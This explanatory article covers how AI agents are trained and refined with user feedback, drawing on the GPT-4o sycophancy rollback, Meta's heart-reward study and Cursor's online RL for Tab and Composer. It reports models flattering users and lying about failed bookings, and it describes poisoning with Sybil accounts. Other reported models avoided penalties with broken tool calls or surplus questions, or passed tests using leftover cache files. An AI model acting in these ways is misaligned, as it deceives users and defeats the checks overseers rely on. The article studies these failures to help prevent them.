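# Refining AI agents with feedback from many users: which signals to use and how to resist manipulation

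## How feedback from many users can change an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. It takes actions such as opening files, running code, searching documents and calling other software until it finishes or gives up. One agent often serves thousands of people with similar tasks. They rate its results, correct them, use them or discard them, and developers can use these responses to change the agent. A feedback signal is any record of a user's judgement or behaviour used for this purpose.

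Suppose a firm with offices in Leeds, Lyon and Osaka runs one spreadsheet agent for all its staff. An accountant in Leeds asks for the year's travel costs by department. The agent builds the sheet but leaves the last row out of the sum. The accountant types "you left out December", gets a corrected version and uses it. The software logs the whole task in a session record, which includes the request, the agent's actions, the replies and the outcome. After a month the team that runs the agent has several thousand records, and forty of them show the same complaint. The team uses an aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one score, ranking or update. Its rule is a crude one, which is to investigate any complaint that more than twenty sessions share. The team confirms the fault, changes the agent, tests the new version on old requests and releases it to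 all three offices. Staff in Osaka who never complained now work with a different agent, and their sessions go into next month's records.

The chipmaker NVIDIA ran a loop of this sort on NVInfo, an internal assistant that answers questions for more than 30,000 employees. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff gave 495 thumbs-down in the first three months. The engineers traced failures to specific components, partly by hand and partly with automatic classifiers. The component that routes each question to one of seven specialist modules had picked the wrong one in 26 cases (5.25%). For example, it sent a question about vacation days at NVIDIA Canada to the module for public holidays, when the answer was in the company's policies. The system had reworded the question badly in roughly another 3.2% of cases, an estimate from about half the sample. The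 team retrained both components, and the new router reached 96% accuracy with a model about a tenth the size of the old one. Still, the two repairs addressed fewer than one complaint in ten. A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy but not why, so engineers need other evidence to find the cause, and even the users who added a comment sometimes blamed the wrong thing.

### What the feedback changes

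Feedback can act on the model's weights, on the written material that the model reads, or on the choice of which version people get.

Training changes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it that determine its output. NVIDIA did this in batches. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does it continuously. While people use the agent, a separate server scores each action by what happened next, and a training process updates the weights in the background. Training can change behaviour that would be hard to write down as a rule. But it is expensive and can erase older skills, and every update needs new safety tests.

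Written material is easier to change. It may be a skill, an instruction file that an agent loads for a recurring kind of task, or a shared memory of short rules. For the spreadsheet agent, one rule might be "When adding up a monthly table, check that the range includes the final row." Anyone on the team can read that sentence and delete it if it causes trouble. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much such rules can improve an agent whose model weights stay fixed. The agent worked through 97 simulated bank-service tasks four times and wrote a rule into memory after each attempt. When the only feedback was a verdict of right or wrong, the success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When feedback on failed attempts also included the correct sequence of actions, it rose to 2.6 times. The conditions were favourable because the verdicts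 came from the benchmark's own checker, which does not misjudge, and the same tasks kept coming back.

Developers can use feedback to choose between versions of an agent that they have already built. They give version A to half the staff and version B to the other half, or show people two answers side by side, and keep the version that does better. This requires no new training or new text.

A shared agent can still be customised by adding settings for each user or group to a common base. Users in Lyon want decimal commas and users in Osaka want yen without decimals, while a missing row is wrong everywhere, so someone has to separate complaints that apply to everyone from those that reflect local or personal preferences. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to sort critical remarks from real chatbot conversations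 by whether they should apply to every future user with the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% should. A typical remark that should not came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan. The figure is approximate, since a human annotator who reviewed 165 of the model's verdicts marked 86.1% as correct, but a team that wrote every correction into the common base would impose many personal tastes on everyone.

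### Kinds of signal

Explicit ratings are judgements that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. They are fairly clear but very scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. One way to get more ratings is to make rating part of the job. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb's customer-support staff choose between pairs of drafted replies and record whether they adopted a draft and why. The company's retraining cycle shrank from months to weeks.

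A behavioural signal is a judgement that developers infer from what the user does next, such as keeping an edit, repeating a request or leaving. These signals are far more common than explicit ratings. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased requests and 65 clicks on the dislike button across 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. But behavioural signals are hard to interpret. A person who shares an answer may be pleased with it or may be showing a friend how bad it is. Inaction is even harder to interpret because, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, a satisfied user may not copy the answer. What users do also depends on the type of output. People copy a formula but only read an explanation, so a count of copies would favour formulas whatever their quality.

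Directive feedback describes what the agent should have done, not only whether the result was good. Wang and colleagues give the example "you should have checked the file first". Most turns contain no such remark, so their system combines these remarks with plain good-or-bad scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to repair answers that users had criticised, once with the user's remark and once without. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the remark and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. The remarks again helped both models, the smaller one more, on a second set of answers, where the researchers had planted the errors and the judge agreed well with people. There, the larger model improved from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller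 from 42.7% to 77.9%.

A session record may also contain an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the tests passed or the ledger balanced. Such a check is usually the best evidence available, but many tasks have none.

### From choices to scores

Choices between pairs have to become numbers before a team can rank versions or train on them. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score, r, and ties the scores to the choices by a formula:

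P(A preferred to B) = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and rA and rB are the scores of A and B. Dividing the top and bottom by e^rA leaves 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)), so only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 10 and 9. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73% for A, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. In practice, the gap is estimated from people's choices. If 73 people in 100 prefer layout A for a budget sheet, the gap that fits best is ln(73/27), almost exactly 1.

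The single score doesn't show who disagreed with whom. Suppose that 60 raters in Leeds all want layout A and 40 in Lyon all want layout B. The fitted gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.4, the same as if each of the 100 raters had a 60% chance of choosing A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) therefore treats pooling choices as an aggregation rule that determines whose preferences count, even when no one intended it to.

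Scores for two layouts don't help developers judge a sheet that nobody has rated, so they train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which would produce the next word, with one that produces a single number. They feed it pairs of answers to the same request along with the choices people made, and adjust its weights until the Bradley–Terry formula assigns those choices as high a probability as possible. The finished model can score any new answer. During training, the agent produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to favour the kinds of answer that score well. A penalty grows as the agent's output drifts away from that of the model it started as. Without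 this penalty, the agent tends to learn to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. For example, if raters happened to like sheets with charts, the agent may start putting six charts on every sheet. Raising the measured score in ways that don't serve the measure's purpose is called reward hacking. The penalty reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

### What more raters can cure

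Single judgements are unreliable, so the obvious answer is to collect many. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of judging a sheet correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all of three raters are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. A majority of three is right about 78% of the time, and the same calculation for eleven raters gives about 92%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, it depends on assumptions about the voters' competence and independence, and both can fail. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%, so extra raters make the majority less accurate.

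A lack of independence is harder to notice. When raters' errors are correlated, n raters are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of just 0.1, the vote of a thousand people is about as steady as that of ten independent people. The effect on bias can be worse. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 evaluators would, but the random scatter in their average falls to 29% of one evaluator's, so the average looks much more certain than a single evaluator's judgment while being nearly as biased.

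Developers often use AI judges to read feedback at scale, but different judges can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine language models gave the right answer 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. This is relevant to systems like OpenClaw-RL, which queries one judging model several times and takes the majority answer. Repeating the query reduces chance variation but doesn't correct the model's systematic errors.

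Adding raters does not reduce an error they all share. If the spreadsheet agent skips hidden rows and the totals still look plausible, ten thousand users will approve the sheet just as ten would. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, observed something close to this with small models that trained every night on the attempts their simulated users seemed to approve. In a customer-service test, the customer could see the conversation but not the database where the agent did its work. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had politely thanked the agent. Interpreting the reactions better could not have helped, because the customers did not know the agent had failed.

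### Four sources of bad feedback

Carelessness is the mildest problem with user feedback. People click without reading or hit the wrong button, but their mistakes don't lean in any one direction. Adding more raters helps, as does giving less weight to raters with a poor record.

Even honest, attentive users can share a bias. Most of the staff may prefer a confident, well-formatted sheet to a plain one with a warning that two invoices are missing. An agent trained on such ratings drifts towards sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Ten times as many ratings from the same people would make the drift more certain. The correction has to come from outside the group, through a check on outcomes, an expert audit, or raters who do not share the bias.

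Strategic reporting means misstating one's real preferences to pull the shared result towards them. Suppose the three offices each report, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much explanation each sheet should carry, and the agent uses the average. Their true preferences are 4, 5 and 6, which average 5. If the third office reports 9 instead of 6, the average rises to 6, which is what it wanted. A test for careless raters would not catch this office, because it has paid close attention and may be an excellent judge of spreadsheets. An aggregation rule under which exaggeration gains nothing does help.

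Poisoning is the contribution of data designed to make the trained or updated agent behave as the contributor wants. Someone who sells a spreadsheet add-in might approve every sheet that relies on it and reject the rest, hoping the agent will start recommending it to all three offices. Sybil accounts, many accounts run by one party that pose as independent users, make this far more effective. Twelve of them outvote eleven honest raters even when all eleven are right, and because the twelve votes are one opinion, counting them doesn't have the benefit of combining independent judgements. Teams can use the same defences as in security work, which are to make accounts hard to create, cap the influence of each one, and keep provenance, a record of which users and sessions led to each change. If the forty complaints about the missing row came from forty people across three offices, the team can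 fix the formula, but if thirty-eight came from accounts opened on the same afternoon, it should first find out who opened them.

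## ChatGPT's rating buttons and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

ChatGPT lets people mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 about 500 million people used it each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI released a new version of that model on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, gives the company's fullest account of its reasoning. OpenAI conceded there that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user wrote of having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

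### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests showed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

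Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared material, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking with each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether subjective impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

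For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the new version, called HH internally, stood out among several candidates in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

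The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it shared a signal with training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, and the test's measures included thumbs ratings as well as side-by-side choices and usage. If users liked flattery, that preference would push the model towards it in training and then make the result look like an improvement in the test.

Outside the test, the most vocal users complained at once. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But that version, from March, was also one of the last couple of updates that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,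 had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not restore an older version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over behavioural issues, such as problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned an optional trial phase for interested users, and promised to list known limitations when it announces updates. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

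The commercial pressure to please users remained. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

### How a modest weight can make flattery win

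OpenAI has not published its reward weights, but an invented example shows how such a shift can happen. One real user asked ChatGPT, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. Suppose that in training the model can give either an honest answer or a flattering one to a question like this. The main reward gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The ratings reward, which predicts what users will click, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The developers add the two together, with a weight w on the ratings:

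total = main + w × ratings

The honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.4w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w, so they tie at w = 0.4. With a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores higher, 0.92 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00, even though the honest one still gets the higher main reward.

In the same example, two changes can each pass a test alone but fail it when combined. Suppose one team adds the ratings reward at a weight of 0.3, which is safe. Another team makes an unrelated change that raises the main reward for the flattering answer from 0.6 to 0.7. Without the ratings, this is also safe because the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.8. With both changes, the honest answer scores 0.92 and the flattering one 0.97. OpenAI gave the same kind of explanation for the April update, but it did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of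 the individual changes.

Users clicked on answers they liked, and nobody attacked the system with Sybil accounts or a voting campaign to plant bad behaviour. A filter for fraudulent or careless ratings would therefore have found little to remove.

Meta, which runs the chatbot Meta AI, tested such weights in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message. They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight on this reward, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

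| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells are a case of reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and sometimes marked down justified refusals. Meta's results changed gradually rather than flipping at a single point like the invented example, as one would expect when a model handles many kinds of request, each with its own tipping point.

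### An earlier warning from simulated users

Some months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported laboratory results more serious than flattery. The experiment used small models, mainly one with 8 billion weights, and other language models played the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a model that had already had safety training and put it in four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking travel, advice on risky choices, and political questions. In each round they collected conversations, labelled the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and trained the model on these labels. Their training method, KTO, learns from single answers labelled good or bad, the same form as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

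Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking software failed, but users couldn't see this. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In the therapy setting, there were two groups of users. The background notes for one group suggested people who were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The notes for the other group suggested independent people, who did not reward this behavior. Even when only 2% of users were in the easily swayed group, the trained model encouraged harmful habits in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a team that looked only at averages across all users would have missed the problem. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were also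 the same as before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in safety training data, up to 75% of the total. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, but scores on the standard tests improved, which made the model look safer than it was. Second, they used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The four versions of this filter they tried often helped, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

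The 2024 experiment depended on the assumption that some real users approve of answers that may harm them, and later evidence supports it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It used an automated classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or take over personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to do so had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The study is observational, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. It also did not test whether training on these ratings would make a model single out vulnerable people.

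### Who presses the buttons

Few users rate anything, as Nam and colleagues found at Google, and those who do are an unusual group. In the Meta study, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of *Asta*, a set of AI tools for scientific research, rated fewer than 2% of reports. The paper also notes that raters select themselves, and it measures success by clicks on links instead.

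Self-selection can make an unpopular change look popular. Suppose a spreadsheet agent starts opening every reply with a compliment, and 10,000 people see it. A thousand are delighted, and 5% of them press thumbs-up, giving 50 votes. The other 9,000 are mildly annoyed, but only 0.2% of them press thumbs-down, giving 18. The dashboard shows 74% approval for a habit that 90% of users dislike. The team could detect this by surveying a random sample of users, including people who never rate anything.

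The group that rates also differs by topic and can change over time. Meta's hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns mostly from those uses. In the Claude ratings, conversations with potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. A team that compares this year's approval rate with last year's may be comparing two different groups of people.

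### Why the feedback says so little

Even willing users often struggle to say what is wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, a study presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, interviewed 16 people about their conversations with chatbots. The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback:

- The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user restarts or gives up instead of correcting it.
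- Checking the chatbot's claims takes so much effort that people skip it.
- Users can see that an answer is wrong but can't put the reason into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- Users send too little information, often just the same request again.

Some of the less experienced users didn't know that they could give feedback at all.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel with clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people each did one writing task with this interface and one with ordinary ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that referred to the task's goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that said what to change rose from 66% to 91%. Clarity changed little (78% against 85%, a difference that could easily be chance). People wrote more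 than twice as much per message, and nine of the twenty felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They did not rate their productivity or the finished text significantly higher.

The participants were volunteers from technology companies and universities who were correcting their own drafts, so they had more reason to make the effort than someone who rates an answer for the benefit of future users. The researchers suggest using such comments as training data but did not test this.

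The feedback form can also lose information. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Twenty-four eBay specialists then assessed the feedback tools of 12 products against 11 criteria, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype while imagining that something had gone wrong.

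The users understood thumbs as a quick verdict on whether an answer was helpful. When the imagined problem was more serious, such as harmful content, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the worst failures. People also disagreed about what they were rating. Under a reply with both text and product listings, a thumbs-down could refer to the text, the listings or the whole feature. Some existing forms offered reasons users might not understand, such as "Being lazy", and most did not explain what would happen to the feedback.

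Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs buttons directly below the output, with a short label, followed by six to eight preset reasons, an "Other" option and a large comment box. Everything after the thumbs vote should be optional, because people who think they must explain themselves may leave without voting. They also recommend a separate link for reporting serious problems and a clear statement of who will see the feedback and how the company will use it.

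These recommendations rest on what people understood and preferred. The testers were asked to report a problem, so the sessions could not show how many people would report one unprompted. They also could not show whether the answers would improve a model. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests. Better forms would have only partly fixed the GPT-4o problem. A preset reason such as "inaccurate" separates accuracy from tone only if the user notices the inaccuracy, and a user who enjoys the praise has no reason to open the form.

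### The case for keeping the buttons

Explicit ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the tasks people bring to the product. Paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may have different priorities from users. Even in its account of the failed update, OpenAI said the thumbs signal was often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". NVIDIA's engineers, for example, used thumbs-downs to find questions that their assistant had sent to the wrong module.

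Ratings are also linked to later use. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of thumbs-ups on a user's first day was associated with 5% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-downs was associated with 7% lower odds. This is weaker support for ratings than it seems, because people also came back more often to the sycophantic HH. Meta's reward model also predicted how many hearts new versions would receive, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions, which is more useful to developers. Han and colleagues recommend using the model as a check before release, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since by itself it mainly rewards a positive tone.

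A biased rating does less harm when it only prompts someone to look at a conversation. An engineer who opens a session record after a thumbs-down can see whether the agent made a mistake or merely told the user something unwelcome, but a training process that turns the same click into a reward treats both cases alike. In April 2025, ratings used in training helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and user feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

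## Cursor's coding agent: learning from what users do

Programmers seldom rate the code an AI writes for them, but their editor can record whether they keep, rewrite or delete it. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has trained two of its models on signals like these. Tab suggests the next change as someone types. Composer is an agent that takes a request in words, reads files, runs commands and edits code. The product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, but *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it kept its agent harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and context.

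### When Tab should stay silent

Tab, Cursor's code-suggestion model, came first. Cursor published Tab's training method in September 2025, when the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could predict the programmer's next step, so Tab should not always make a suggestion. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had used a separate filter to hide any suggestion scoring below 15%, but Cursor wanted the suggestion model itself to learn when to show nothing.

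Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. The model maximizes its average reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Developers can choose any other threshold t by setting the reward to 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Choosing 25% is a judgement about users' time, because it assumes that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes into account the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and make more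 suggestions.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was almost entirely in fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70.

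### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer. Coding models learn mainly in simulated environments, where a computer can run their code and check it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions. Their loop uses real people instead:

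1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction into rewards.
3. A training process adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse.
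5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours. The hurry has a mathematical reason, which the account of Tab sets out. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, where the policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible actions. The model acts with some randomness, and each update follows the rule

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π(action | situation))

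Here π is the probability of the action in that situation, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the weights. The average on the right covers the actions the current model takes, weighted by how often it takes them. An update changes how often the model takes each action, so the old records no longer match its behavior.

Suppose users prefer shorter explanations, and an update makes Composer's explanations shorter. In the old records, short explanations still beat long ones, so training on those records again would shorten the explanations further, even if users now find them too short. The old records contain no reactions to explanations that short. Engineers can correct part of the mismatch by reweighting old records. But if the old version took an action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 40% of the time, each record of that action would have to count forty times, and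 a few chance reactions could dominate the update. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch, according to Jackson and colleagues.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the user reactions that the agent is trained on, and OpenAI's test of GPT-4o had the same weakness. But bad code often fails to run, which gives programmers a check that flattered chatbot users lack.

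The figures describe a model that Cursor has since replaced. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports benchmark results but no comparable figures from live users. Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (July 2026) covers another model that the AI company SpaceXAI trained with Cursor.

### Two cases of reward hacking

Cursor deliberately set Tab's reward to zero when it makes no suggestion, but accidentally gave Composer a similar way to avoid a penalty during training. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in a valid format, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Those examples could never count against the model, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

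Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt gets 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call, which gets 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, a real attempt is better again.

The other case was subtler because asking a clarifying question is often the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score but a question could not. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many questions. With the numbers above, a question would earn more reward than an edit whenever the edit had less than a 50% chance of success, however clear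 the request was. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the drop while monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate steadied.

Cursor did not publish the new formula. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question the agent asks. With a penalty of 0.2, editing would have a higher expected reward than asking whenever the edit's chance of success was above 40%. Too large a penalty would bring back the over-eager edits that the questions were meant to prevent.

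Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. People with work to finish object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. This works only for faults that users can notice, and it was the engineers' chart of edit rates that revealed Composer's surplus questions.

Simulated training also has loopholes. For Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working codebases and trained the model to rebuild them, using automatic tests as the reward. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct outside code it needed. Monitoring tools that use AI agents helped Cursor find these cases.

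### What acceptance leaves out

A Tab suggestion counts as accepted when the programmer presses a key, often seconds after it appears, but the programmer may delete it a minute later. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that follow the agent's work for longer. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the second, Cursor has a language model read the user's next message. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes a stack trace (the error report from a crashed program).

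These measures still depend on what the user notices. Code can stay in a project because nobody has looked at it again, and users may delete a useful prototype after they finish with it. They might discover a rounding error in an invoicing program only at the end of the quarter, when nobody remembers which lines the agent wrote.

Late feedback is also hard to use in a fast training loop. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. With a new version every five hours, a defect that a user finds after three weeks came from a model about a hundred versions old. In policy gradient training, evidence that old is of little use for adjusting the current weights, but it can still help engineers write a new release test or correct the reward.

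Cursor has published some longer-term measures from a study of organisations that use its product. After the agent became the default mode, organisations that were already customers merged 39% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) relative to the trend in organisations without Cursor. Teams did not revert these changes at a significantly different rate, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. This is some evidence against a large hidden increase in defects. But the study compared organisations that had chosen Cursor with others that had not, and it measured the effect of introducing the agent, not of training it on users' reactions.

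Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks in the background, users will respond less often but will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which the same loop could train on those organisations' own sessions.

### Learning from what users ask for next

When a user keeps an edit, that is only one signal about a session that may contain hundreds of actions. The user's next message can show which action went wrong. OpenClaw-RL learns from these messages and from the score it gives each action, which is +1, −1 or 0. When a message contains a usable correction, a judging model turns it into a short hint. Wang and colleagues call the hint a directive signal and the score an evaluative signal.

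To learn from a hint, the system compares the probabilities of the most likely next words with and without the hint, at each point in the original reply. It then trains the model towards the probabilities with the hint. Suppose the user says that the agent should have checked the file first. Without this hint, the model gives "Open" a 10% chance of being the first word, and with it, 60%. Training raises the chance of "Open" and leaves alone the words that the hint doesn't affect. The system also limits the influence of one hint by capping the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities at 1. Here the difference is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, so the system reduces it to 1.

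Wang and colleagues tested this with language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who shared one small agent. Each had a style preference that the opening request did not reveal. The teacher, for example, wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions needed before the agent's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. It took an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints alone took longest because too few replies contain one, even though hints carry more information than scores.

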